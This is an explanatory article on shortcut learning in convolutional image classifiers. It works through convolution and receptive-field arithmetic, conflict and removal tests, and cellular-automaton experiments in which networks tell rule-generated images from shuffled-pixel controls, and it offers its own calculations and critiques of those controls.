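# Shortcut learning in convolutional networks: how local image statistics replace the signal a network was meant to learn

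## What a shortcut is and what a convolutional network measures

Convolutional neural networks are computer programs that recognise what an image shows. Their designers collect images labelled with the right answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers agree with the labels. The trained network then usually does well on new images from the same source, but sometimes for a reason nobody intended. If most pictures of cows also contain grass, a network can score highly by detecting grass, and it then fails on a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped such failures under one name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut, roughly in their sense, is a decision rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails when some incidental regularity of those images changes.

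Which shortcuts a convolutional network is likely to take depends a good deal on what its arithmetic computes cheaply.

### From pixels to a class score

A greyscale image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The basic operation, convolution, uses a filter, which is a much smaller grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath, adds the nine products and writes the total into a new grid. It then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. A filter with +1 down its left column, 0 in the middle and −1 down its right column gives zero on a patch of uniform brightness and a large number where a bright area has a dark one to its right. The new grid, called a feature map, records where in the image the filter's pattern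 occurs. The network usually sets the negative values to zero (ReLU) and feeds the maps from all its filters into the next layer, whose filters combine them.

Because the weights are the same at every position, moving an object ten pixels to the right shifts the feature map ten pixels to the right too. This is called equivariance. Pooling then discards some or all of the information about position. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes pooling as sliding a window over the feature map and replacing the contents with a summary, typically the average or the maximum. Many modern networks end with global average pooling, which averages each filter's entire map into one number. A final layer combines these numbers in a weighted sum to score each class.

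A filter followed by a global average in effect measures how much of a small pattern an image contains, regardless of where the pattern appears. This measurement is a local statistic, and a convolutional network can compute one with a single layer.

A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it, and it is larger in deeper layers. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a rule for its width. The width starts at 1, and each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the earlier layers. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves per step. Three layers of 3-by-3 filters with stride 1 reach 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels across; with stride 2 in every layer they reach 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. By this rule, the receptive field of the final units is 212 pixels wide in VGG-16, a widely used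 network from 2014, 483 in ResNet-50 and 1,027 in ResNet-101. The usual input from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that many of these networks train on, is only 224 pixels wide.

A unit's receptive field contains all the pixels that can affect it, but even when the field covers the whole picture, those pixels do not affect the unit equally. Pixels near the centre of the field reach the unit by many more paths than pixels at the edge. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, so the effective field, where pixels have a significant influence, fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. With common random starting weights, some deep networks begin with a small effective field that grows during training. This plausibly gives small patterns an early advantage,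 though the size of the field does not by itself determine what a network ends up using.

### Why training rewards any feature that lowers the loss

Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the whole network as one differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. Training needs a loss, which measures how bad the scores are. The common choice is cross-entropy. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the loss for an image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct class. A *p* of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a *p* of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. An optimiser then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

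When the network trains on an image, the last-layer weight that connects a feature to the correct class increases by an amount proportional to (1 − *p*) × *a*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that class and *a* is the feature's value on the image. The feature affects this update only through its value, so a feature with higher values in one class than in the others gains weight for that class, whether it measures the outline of an animal or a speck in the corner.

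Once some feature has raised *p* to 0.99, the other factor, (1 − *p*), is a fiftieth of what it was at 0.5, so an equally good second feature gets almost no gradient. Geirhos and colleagues likewise write that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They also stress that the loss is only one of four things that determine which predictor the network learns first, along with the architecture, the training data and the optimiser.

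### Four nested sets of decision rules

Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example with two classes of image, stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. They trained a small fully connected network on these images. Such a network has no sliding filters, and each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but it dropped to random guessing on images where location no longer matched class.

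The example fits into a taxonomy of decision rules, each set lying inside the one before:

- **All possible rules.** Most of these solve nothing. "Answer *star* whenever there is a white pixel" belongs here, since the moons have white pixels too.
- **Rules that fit the training images.** Some of them amount to memorising, and fail on any new image.
- **Rules that also pass a test drawn from the same distribution.** Researchers usually get such a test by splitting one pool of images at random. For stars and moons at least three rules qualify: go by shape, go by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location.
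- **The intended rule.** Here it is shape, which still gives the right answer when the objects change place or size.

Shortcuts are the rules in the third set other than the intended one. More testing on images from the same pool will not expose them. Which rule counts as intended is, as Geirhos and colleagues put it, "in the eye of the beholder", since nothing in the images marks shape as what the network should learn. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the argument, three of the same researchers say there is therefore no reason to expect the network to prefer shape to location, or the reverse. They are right about the data, but the architecture may well supply a reason, because a fully connected network has separate weights for each corner from the start, which makes location very easy to learn.

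Geirhos and colleagues concede in a footnote that a convolutional network would by design not take the location shortcut. This is true of an idealised network, because shared filters followed by global pooling discard position. But most real networks surround the image with a frame of zeros to keep the feature map as large as the image, and Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found that this is enough to reveal location. They placed an identical patch at the top left or the bottom right of an image and trained a network with one layer, a single 5-by-5 filter and global max pooling, which learned to tell the two positions apart perfectly. The filter shifts its response to one side, so the response lands outside the map when the patch is near one corner but stays inside when it is near the opposite corner, which changes the maximum over the map.

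This also works far from the edges. In the same study, a ResNet-18 could still classify location with a black border of 128 pixels on every side, which is wider than the distance from any point in a 224-pixel image to its nearest edge (at most 112 pixels). *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared types of padding and found that zeros add more position information than reflected, repeated or wrapped-around pixels do.

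In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained networks on objects shown at one spot on a canvas and tested them on the same objects everywhere else. Without pretraining on ImageNet, AlexNet and VGG16 performed at chance on the full canvas, and only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the datasets. Elsewhere in their paper, Geirhos and colleagues say only that convolutions make location *harder* to use, and this weaker wording is preferable.

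### Two senses of "uninformative"

The white-pixel rule uses what Geirhos and colleagues call an uninformative feature, meaning one that is useless for predicting the label. People also call a feature uninformative when it is unrelated to the concept they care about, even if it predicts the label perfectly. The position of the stars is uninformative only in this second sense. The two senses are easy to confuse, and an experimenter who confuses them will be surprised when a network relies heavily on a feature that supposedly carries no information.

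The difference shows up when one measures the information. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, attached a texture to each image, with as many textures as classes, and let the texture match the true class with probability *p*. With *K* equally common classes and the mismatches spread evenly, the texture then carries

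log₂ *K* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ [(1 − *p*)/(*K* − 1)]

bits about the label. For ten classes this is zero at *p* = 0.1, where the texture matches no more often than chance. It is about 1.7 bits at *p* = 0.75, and at *p* = 1 it reaches the full 3.3 bits needed to name the class. The texture has nothing to do with the intended concept in any of these cases. A shortcut needs a value above zero, and *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies robot controllers that receive instructions in language, builds exactly this into its definition: the irrelevant cue and the task must be statistically dependent in the training data.

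From here on "uninformative" has only the second sense: useless for the intended concept, though predictive of the label.

### Pixel counts and neighbour pairs

Some cues are visible in a list of an image's pixel values with the positions thrown away. How often each value occurs, regardless of where, makes up the image's marginal statistics, better known as its histogram. Other cues exist only in the relation between pixels, and the simplest of these is whether neighbours tend to be alike. A 4-by-4 checkerboard and a copy with the same pixels in random order show the difference (B is black, W is white):

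```
checkerboard     shuffled copy
B W B W          B B W B
W B W B          W W B B
B W B W          W W W B
W B W B          B W W B
```

Both grids have 8 black and 8 white pixels, so their marginal statistics are identical. Each of the 4 rows has 3 pairs of horizontal neighbours, 12 in all, and in the checkerboard every pair has one black and one white pixel. In a shuffled copy, a pixel's neighbour is equally likely to be any of the 15 other pixels, 8 of which have the opposite colour. Each pair therefore has an 8/15 chance of differing in colour, and the expected number of differing pairs is 12 × 8/15 = 6.4. The copy above has 6.

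A filter one pixel wide, followed by a global average, gives the same result for both images, because rearranging the pixels only rearranges the filter's outputs. Two filters that are each two pixels wide can distinguish the images. Take the filters (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), each followed by ReLU, with white as 1 and black as 0. Their outputs sum to 1 where two horizontal neighbors differ and 0 where they match. The average of this sum over all 12 pairs of neighbors is 1 for the checkerboard and about 0.53 for a typical shuffled copy. Only 16 of the 12,870 ways to arrange the pixels make all 12 pairs differ, so a network that labels an image a checkerboard when all 12 differ will mislabel about one shuffled copy in 800.

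Four weights are enough for this task, and the resulting rule does not involve a checkerboard in any sense a person would recognise. It would accept a grid whose rows alternate correctly but do not line up with one another. This matters when pixel shuffling is used as an experimental control, because shuffling equalises the histogram but changes the neighbour statistics, which a network can still use to tell shuffled images from the originals.

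### Conflict tests and removal tests

To find out which rule a network has learned, researchers have to break the correlation between the unintended cue and the intended signal. In a conflict test, they build images in which the cue indicates one class and the signal indicates another. In a removal test, they delete or suppress either the cue or the signal and measure how much accuracy falls.

Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to name four shapes, each filled with one of four textures. In training, the texture was a strong guide to the shape. The network was right on 89.4% of test images that kept this link, but on only 5.6% of images where the texture and shape conflicted. On these conflict images, it gave the class associated with the texture 87.9% of the time. The unfamiliarity of the images cannot explain accuracy so far below the 25% expected from guessing. The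 method is valuable because it shows that the errors consistently follow the texture.

A conflict test doesn't show whether a network learned anything about the signal it didn't follow. Park and colleagues also laid textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object and fitted simple classifiers to raw pixels and to the fixed outputs of six pretrained networks, not all of them convolutional. When the texture always matched the object in training, the classifiers averaged 11.4% accuracy on images where the two conflicted, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The same classifiers averaged 35.6% when the texture was removed, so they had learned something about the objects, but the texture overrode it when the two conflicted.

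Whether a network appears to prefer shape or texture also depends on how much of each cue the image contains. The best-known conflict images, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) faded the background texture in these images to white and gradually restored it. A ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the texture returned. A network is more likely to follow a cue that covers more of the image. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that one of the two cues is often unrecognisable even to people, and that the usual score, a ratio, hides how well the network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right receives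 the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

For reasons like these, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, prefer tests that remove cues to tests that put them in conflict. They argue that a network may follow a cue in a conflict test because it is conspicuous, even though ordinary recognition depends on something else. Removal tests are much older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, which rats can barely see. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

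Removing a cue also damages the image. Accuracy may fall because the network relied on the cue, or because the operation destroyed much of what distinguishes the classes for any observer. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to separate these explanations. They measured damage as the loss of separation between classes in a fixed set of handcrafted image features, then compared two kinds of suppression at equal damage. They ranked the two cues in the opposite order from Burgert and colleagues. They had also switched to a different operation for disrupting shape, so matching the damage may not explain the entire reversal, but their result makes it hard to rely on comparisons of raw accuracy losses.

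Randomising a cue does not remove it. Suppose the stars and moons appear in every corner equally often. Location still points to the right class in half the images and to the wrong one in the other half. A network that relies on location will score 50% whether it has learned nothing about shape or has learned a fair amount that location overrides.

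## Patterned images against their own shuffled pixels

A photograph of a cow contains too many cues for anyone to list everything that might give away its label. *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations* (Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using images generated from simple mathematical rules. The networks had to decide whether an image followed a particular rule or was a copy of such an image with its pixels in random order. The rule is the intended signal, and shuffling is meant to remove any other way to tell the two kinds of image apart. For some rules, however, a good deal of other information still distinguishes them.

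### From a rule to an image

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once according to one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the elementary cellular automaton, a cell is either black (0) or white (1), and its next colour depends only on its own colour and the colours of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have 8 possible colourings, so a rule is a list of 8 outcomes, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such lists. This one is rule 30:

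```
left, centre, right   111  110  101  100  011  010  001  000
new centre cell        0    0    0    1    1    1    1    0
```

The name comes from the lower line, which is the number 30 in binary.

Lei and colleagues give an example that starts from the row 1001110110. The row wraps around, so the left neighbour of the first cell is the last cell. The first cell and its neighbours are therefore 010, which the table maps to 1. The second cell and its neighbours are 100, which also maps to 1. The remaining eight neighbourhoods are 001, 011, 111, 110, 101, 011, 110 and 101, which map to 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The new row is 1111000100.

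To make each image, the researchers started with a row of 224 random cells, applied the rule 223 times and stacked the rows from top to bottom. The result is 224 by 224 pixels, the usual ImageNet size. Every random start gives a different image, so the supply is practically endless.

### What shuffling equalises

For each patterned image, Lei and colleagues made a negative example by shuffling its pixels, because they did not want to introduce differences that could act as "learning shortcuts". Rule 4, for example, makes a cell white only if the cell is already white and both its neighbours are black, so from the second row on only about one cell in eight is white. If the negative pixels were chosen at random with equal odds of black and white, about half would be white, and a network could classify every image correctly by measuring brightness. A shuffled copy contains exactly the same 50,176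 pixel values as the original, so brightness cannot distinguish the two.

Some evidence suggests that the share of white cells affects networks in practice. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning with Numerical Computation for the Wolfram Cellular Automata*, a convolutional network learned to tell ten elementary rules apart. Its accuracy fell to about 90% when the test images started from a different share of white cells than the training images. The network may have relied partly on that share, though the study also suggests that some rules don't develop their distinctive patterns from those starting conditions.

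As with the checkerboard, the relations between pixels differ between the two classes. Under Rule 30, if a cell and its right neighbour are both black, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour in the next row, and otherwise it takes the opposite colour. From a random start, a pixel therefore matches the pixel diagonally up and to its left in only a quarter of positions, or about 12,500 of the 49,952 that have a row above them. In a shuffled copy, the two match about half the time, in roughly 25,000 positions, give or take 112. The two small filters that separated the checkerboard from its shuffled copy would also separate these classes if their weights were placed diagonally.

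Detecting rule 30 is easier than computing it, because the network needs only the diagonal statistic to reject the shuffled copies. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) points out that a single threshold unit, which adds up its inputs and compares the total with a cut-off, cannot compute the rule, so the network needs intermediate steps to work out the next row.

### Where the networks begin to fail

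Lei and colleagues then made the rules more complicated. They allowed each cell between 2 and 6 states (*n*) and let its next state depend on between 2 and 20 neighbours (*k*). As a measure of difficulty they used a quantity they call latent space entropy:

*S* = (1 + *k*) ln *n*

A rule is defined by a list with one entry for each of the *n*^(1+*k*) possible colourings of a cell and its *k* neighbours, and *S* is the natural logarithm of the list's length. Elementary rules have *S* = 3 ln 2 = 2.08, and rules with three states and two neighbours have *S* = 3 ln 3 = 3.30.

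For each pair of *n* and *k* that they tried, the researchers drew five rules at random. For each rule they used 4,000 patterned and 4,000 shuffled images for training and 1,000 of each for testing. They converted the test accuracy *A* into a "loss of predictability":

Loss = 100% × (1 − *A*)/(1 − 0.5)

A perfect network has a loss of 0% and a coin flip has a loss of 100%. An accuracy of 90% gives a loss of 0.1/0.5 = 20%.

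The experiments used three networks, VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet, all already trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning adjusted only the final fully connected layers. Retraining started from the same ImageNet weights but adjusted every layer. With rule 30, VGG19 reached nearly perfect accuracy under both methods in fewer than 100 passes through the training images.

Fine-tuning is the more informative of the two because it leaves the convolutional filters unchanged from their training on photographs. In ResNet18 and GoogleNet, it trains only a weighted sum of feature maps, each averaged over the whole image. If such a network succeeds, the average responses of these filters must already differ between the two classes, since fine-tuning cannot create a new detector for the rule.

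As *S* increased, all three networks went from almost no loss to almost total loss. Results for different combinations of *n* and *k* fell roughly on one S-shaped curve. Failures started as *S* approached 10, where the list that defines a rule has about 22,000 entries. Retraining moved the transition to a higher *S* and made it sharper, but did not remove it. More training images would probably not have helped, since the researchers found that their datasets were already larger than a learnable rule seemed to need.

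*S* describes a whole class of rules, so it is a crude measure of any single rule. Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random and rule 8 produces almost nothing, yet both have *S* = 2.08. With two states and 20 neighbours, *S* is 14.6, far beyond the transition, but that class includes the rule "keep your present colour", which produces vertical stripes that any of these networks should detect. Performance also varied within a class. The researchers trained VGG19 on each of the 256 elementary rules, using smaller images of 50 by 50 pixels. The fine-tuned version fell short of perfect on four rules that can produce chaotic patterns, while the retrained version was perfect on all 256.

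*Probing the Inductive Bias of Neural Networks through Learning Random Cellular Automata* measures the complexity of the pattern instead. It reports that patterns become harder to learn as the number of parts a network must consider at once increases, and that this number predicts learnability with surprising accuracy. By this measure, the keep-your-colour rule would count as easy no matter how many neighbours it nominally had.

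Networks should also have trouble near *S* = 10 for a statistical reason that Lei and colleagues do not discuss. A random two-state rule is a list of coin flips. The longer the list, the weaker the typical correlation between a new cell and any one cell, or combination of cells, above it. The typical strength is one over the square root of the list's length, or *e*^(−*S*/2), where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is 0.35 for elementary rules but only 0.007 at *S* = 10. A shuffled image also contains chance correlations, with a typical strength of 1/√49,952, or 0.0045. The two strengths are equal when *S* = ln 49,952, about 10.8.

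Beyond that point, a typical single correlation is too weak to separate an image from its shuffled copy, and a network has to combine many of them. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that the cells stay about half white and nearly independent within a row. But it suggests that the transition may depend on image size as well as on how complicated a rule the networks can represent. If so, doubling the width and height of the images should raise the transition by about ln 4, or 1.4, which would be easy to test.

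### Shuffling everything outside a central square

Lei and colleagues next tested how much of the pattern a network needs. They left a square in the centre of each patterned image intact, shuffled all the pixels outside it, and varied the size of the square. With elementary rules, GoogleNet's performance barely dropped until the square had nearly vanished. With harder rules that the networks could still learn, performance fell steadily as the square shrank.

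We would expect roughly this from a network that averages a local statistic over the whole image. With rule 30, a square that covers 5% of the image removes about 620 diagonal matches, more than five times the chance variation of 112, so the average still identifies the image. A rule with weaker correlations changes the count by less per pixel, so it needs a larger square to produce the same difference.

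The paper's description of the harder rules contains an error. It gives them *S* = 7.62 but lists them under *k* = 2 and *n* = 2, which would make them elementary rules with *S* = 2.08. They can't all be elementary, because there are only 256 elementary rules and one rule on the list is number 1,021,279. With two states, *S* = 7.62 requires *k* = 10, since 11 ln 2 = 7.62.

Even with *k* = 10, the rule numbers look unusually small. Such a rule has 2,048 outcomes, but a number near one million has only 20 or 21 binary digits. If the numbering works as it does for rule 30, at least 2,027 of the outcomes are black, compared with about 1,024 for a rule drawn at random. The harder rules may therefore be quite unusual for their class, and the steady decline is weaker evidence about *S* than it appears.

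### Rule 8, which leaves two rows

The five elementary rules in the central-square test were 8, 18, 4, 22 and 19. Rule 8 has a single white outcome, for 011: a cell is white in the next row only if it is white now, its left neighbour is black and its right neighbour is white. Applied to the starting row from the rule 30 example, it gives:

```
1001110110
0001000100
0000000000
```

The same thing happens from any starting row. Each white cell in the second row marks the left end of a run of white cells in the first, so no two white cells in the second row can be adjacent. The second row therefore contains no 011, and every later row is black.

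The paper does not calculate what this means for the shuffled control, but the calculation is easy. In an image 224 pixels wide, the first row has about 112 white pixels. The combination 011 occurs at one position in eight, so the second row has about 28, and the other 222 rows have none. The image therefore has about 140 white pixels, all in the top two rows. The shuffled copy has the same number, so the histograms are identical, but its white pixels are scattered over the whole image, with an average of just over one in the top two rows.

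A network could therefore separate the classes by checking whether the top of the image is bright. It could also separate them without locating the top, using one filter that responds to two white pixels side by side, followed by a global average. The first row of a patterned image contains about 56 such pairs, while a shuffled copy contains 0.4 on average. Neither method uses the relation between the first row and the second, which is the only place in the image where the rule makes any pixels white.

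*Algorithmic Probability-Guided Machine Learning on Non-Differentiable Spaces* addressed a similar shortcut. The task was to identify which of ten starting rows had produced an automaton image, and the researchers deleted the first row because it would have made the task trivial. In a rule 8 image, deleting the first row would still leave 28 white pixels in the second. Deleting both rows before shuffling would leave an entirely black image, identical to its shuffled copy.

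In the central-square test for this rule, the square is completely black unless it reaches the top two rows, and the white pixels lie scattered around it. In the control, some white pixels usually fall inside the square, so the best available method is to look for an empty patch in the middle. A square covering 10% of the image contains 14 white pixels in an average control, so this method almost never fails. A square covering 1% contains only 1.4 on average, so about a quarter of the controls have an empty square by chance, and no classifier can get the loss much below 25%. An empty square agrees with one outcome of rule 8, that three black cells produce a black one, but 127 other elementary rules have the same outcome.

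A conflict test could show whether a network had learned more than these two shortcuts. Rule 64 is the mirror image of rule 8 and marks the right end of each run of white cells instead of the left. Its images have the same expected number of white pixels at the top and the same expected number of adjacent pairs as rule 8's, so a network that relies on either shortcut will accept them. A network that has learned rule 8 should reject them.

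Lei and colleagues compared each rule with shuffled copies rather than with other rules, so their accuracies cannot settle the matter. In the ten-rule study, a network had to choose between rules. When the starting densities changed, it often mistook rule 16 for rule 18 (41 errors) or rule 48 (19 errors), each of which differs from rule 16 in only one of its eight outcomes.

### What other kinds of shuffling preserve

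So far, the pixels of each image have been shuffled in a new random order. Researchers also use "shuffled" for operations that preserve much more structure. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "random pixels", with a different order for each image, from "shuffled pixels", with one order for the entire dataset. The paper's networks could fit the training images in both cases, so a good fit does not show how much useful structure remains.

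| Operation | Same histogram? | Does position still predict pixel value? | Do neighbour relations survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pixel order for each image | Yes | No | No |
| One pixel order for all images | Yes | Yes, at new positions | Only as relations between fixed, mostly distant positions |
| New tile order for each image | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, inside each tile |
| New row order for each image | Yes | Only across columns | Yes, within each row |

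Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same fixed order loses no information, since anyone who knows the order can reverse it, but it makes the information harder for a convolutional network to extract. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained a small network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 88.9% on the ordinary photographs and 57.3% after one fixed shuffle. A fully connected network, which treats every pixel order alike, scored 59.3% on both. The shuffle removed the advantage that the convolutional network's filters normally give it, but the network still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing, because a given position still tended to be brighter in some classes than in others.

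On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same operation reduced the accuracy of Ivan's network much less, from 99.5% to 98.2%. *Novel applications of Convolutional Neural Networks in the age of Transformers* reports a similar error of about 2% on shuffled digits and concludes that convolutional networks can recognise global patterns without relying on neighbouring pixels. MNIST is an easy test of this because its digits are centred, so a list of which positions contain ink nearly identifies the digit, whatever the order of the list. Objects in CIFAR-10 are not centred, and the result there is much worse.

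*Position* (2025) compared the two kinds of shuffling with a ResNet-50 on MNIST. The test error was 2.2% on unshuffled images, 6.0% when the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same order, and 46.0% when each image had a new order. With a new order for each image, the network could use only the histogram of pixel values, which for a digit mostly reflects the amount of ink.

Shuffling every image's pixels in the same order also hurts denoising. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes a network trained to remove noise from 100,000 faces, all shuffled the same way. It did significantly worse than a network trained on normal faces, although the best possible method would do equally well on both, by restoring the order, removing the noise and shuffling again. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*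 (2019) uses shuffled training images because they keep a network from learning the structure of photographs while matching their pixelwise statistics.

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same order would have made a poor control for the automaton images. The pixels in the top two rows of a rule 8 image would always land in the same 448 positions, and a network could learn some of those positions instead of the rule.

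Patch shuffling is milder still. Ivan cut the CIFAR-10 images into tiles, and even 8-by-8 tiles, 16 to an image, reduced the network's accuracy considerably. When he swapped pixels within a limited distance, accuracy dropped quickly as the distance grew, until it was as low as with a complete shuffle. In automaton images, most of the rule would survive inside the tiles. With 16-by-16 tiles in a 224-by-224 image, 82% of the pixels below the first row still have all three of the cells that determined them in the same tile. To tell a patch-shuffled copy from the original, a network would have to find the seams between tiles or the remaining 18% of those pixels.

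The timing of the shuffling also matters. *ConfuseNN* runs a removal test on published networks that detect signs of natural selection in genetic data, shuffling only the test data to find out which features they depend on. In the automaton experiment, by contrast, the shuffled images are one of the two classes in training, so the network learns whatever distinguishes the two classes, including the side effects of shuffling.

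### Controls that also match pairs of pixels

A stricter negative example would preserve more of the original image while still breaking the rule. The easiest option is to reorder whole rows, which Lei and colleagues did within one quarter of each image in a later experiment on methods for locating important pixels. Reordering the rows of a complete rule 8 image would preserve all 56 pairs of adjacent white pixels, so counting them would no longer distinguish it from the original. This would not help with rule 30, where diagonal matches would return to about half of the positions, as they do after an ordinary shuffle.

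Phase randomisation, a standard technique in signal analysis, goes further. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, and the squared amplitudes form the power spectrum. The technique keeps the amplitudes, assigns random phases and transforms the result back into an image. The power spectrum determines the average product of two pixels at every distance and direction, so the new image matches all the pair correlations of the original, including the diagonal one in rule 30. But its pixels are shades of grey instead of black and white, so the histograms no longer match and a filter one pixel wide can separate the classes.

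A better method for black-and-white images would start from an ordinary shuffled copy and repeatedly swap a black pixel with a white one, keeping the swaps that bring the pair counts closer to those of the original. These swaps never change the histogram. With rule 8, the procedure would gather the white pixels back into a couple of neighbouring rows, though not necessarily at the top. Shifting the images of both classes up or down by a random amount, with wraparound, would then remove height as a cue.

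The existing rule 90 images already meet this stricter test. Rule 90 makes a cell white when exactly one of its two neighbours is white. From a random start, any two nearby pixels match half the time, as in a shuffled copy, so the rule is visible only in groups of three pixels. The retrained VGG19 was perfect on rule 90 too, so it can learn a relation that histograms and pair counts don't capture. The network's perfect score on rule 8 doesn't show that it learned that rule, since counting pairs would have been enough.

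## Two patterns competing in one image

With one pattern in the image, a network either learns it or fails. Lei and colleagues next built images that contained two, so that a network could reach the right answer through either. The left part of each image followed one automaton rule and the right part followed another, in a 50:50 or an 80:20 split. The researchers used 18 values of *S*, the latent space entropy that served as their measure of difficulty, running upwards from 3.47 to 18.02 for the left rule and downwards through the same list for the right one. The easiest rule therefore shares an image with the hardest, and rules of nearly equal difficulty meet in the middle of the series. There are nine different pairs, each of which occurs twice with the sides exchanged:

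| *S* of easier rule | *S* of harder rule | Cells the easier rule reads | Cells the harder rule reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 18.02 | 5 | 13 |
| 4.83 | 16.48 | 3 | 15 |
| 5.38 | 15.25 | 3 | 11 |
| 5.49 | 14.28 | 5 | 13 |
| 6.93 | 12.08 | 5 or 10 | 11 |
| 7.69 | 11.78 | 7 | 17 |
| 8.05 | 11.27 | 5 | 7 |
| 9.01 | 10.40 | 13 | 15 |
| 9.70 | 9.89 | 7 or 14 | 9 |

The cell counts follow from the formula for *S*. For most of these values, the formula has only one solution in the range the researchers used.

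To make the negative examples, Lei and colleagues generated and shuffled each side separately before joining them, so that shuffling would not mix information from the left and right. In the first pair in the table, the easier rule has two states and the harder rule has four, so a patterned image has only the values 0 and 1 on one side and the values 0 to 3 on the other. If the four states are about equally common, shuffling a 50:50 image as a whole would move roughly 6,300 pixels with the values 2 and 3 into the two-state half. A network could then classify every image by checking whether that half contains even one such pixel. Shuffling the sides separately prevents this because it leaves each side's histogram unchanged.

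GoogleNet's loss of predictability followed the loss expected for the easier rule, whichever side that rule was on and even when it filled only a fifth of the image. VGG19 and ResNet18 behaved similarly, and the result also held for images split into top and bottom. But when both rules were of similar, intermediate difficulty, GoogleNet did worse than expected for the easier rule alone, and the shortfall grew when the easier rule filled the smaller part of the image.

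### What accuracy can establish

In the first pair, the network must be using the easier rule. It had no real alternative, because the harder rule, with *S* = 18.02, is far beyond what any of the three networks could learn in the single-rule experiment. The networks began to fail on single rules as *S* approached 10, and the harder rule in every pair has an *S* of at least 9.89, so no pair contains two rules that the networks could both learn comfortably. Towards the middle of the series, where a network might make some use of either rule, we can no longer tell from its accuracy which one it used.

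A similar experiment on small photographs avoids this problem. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked an MNIST digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one class always paired a zero with a car, and images in the other always paired a one with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, and GoogLeNet could learn to classify the photographs without the digits, with 95.4% accuracy.

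Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on the stacked images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced either the digit or the photograph in each test image with one from a randomly drawn image. After the digits were replaced, the networks' scores had no relation to the class. Replacing the photographs left the scores essentially unchanged, although about half the images now combined a digit from one class with a photograph from the other. The networks had ignored the photographs, a signal they could have learned. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the design to ten classes, with digits and photographs matched in training and paired at random in the test. The network again relied mainly on the digits.

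These results make it more plausible that Lei and colleagues' networks would also ignore a harder rule that they could learn, but they can't replace the missing test. Digits and photographs differ in many ways besides difficulty, including how much appearance varies within a class.

Lei and colleagues say that the simplest pattern wins, meaning the one with the smallest neighbourhoods, and suggest that this also explains why networks favour texture over shape. Their experiment cannot establish that neighbourhood size decides the winner, because in at least eight of the nine pairs in the table, the rule with the lower *S* also reads fewer cells, so both explanations make the same prediction. The rule with *S* = 3.47 reads five cells with two states each, while the rule with *S* = 4.83 reads three cells with five states each. Pairing these two would separate the explanations, but the experiment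 never put them in the same image.

### Why two medium rules might be harder than one

Lei and colleagues report the drop in the middle of the series without explaining it. What follows is conjecture.

The simplest explanation is that each rule covers less of the image. GoogleNet averages its feature maps over the whole image, so the average for a filter that detects the left rule also includes irrelevant responses from the right side. If the rule fills a fraction *f* of the image, the average difference between patterned and shuffled images shrinks to *f* times its former size, while the chance variation stays about the same.

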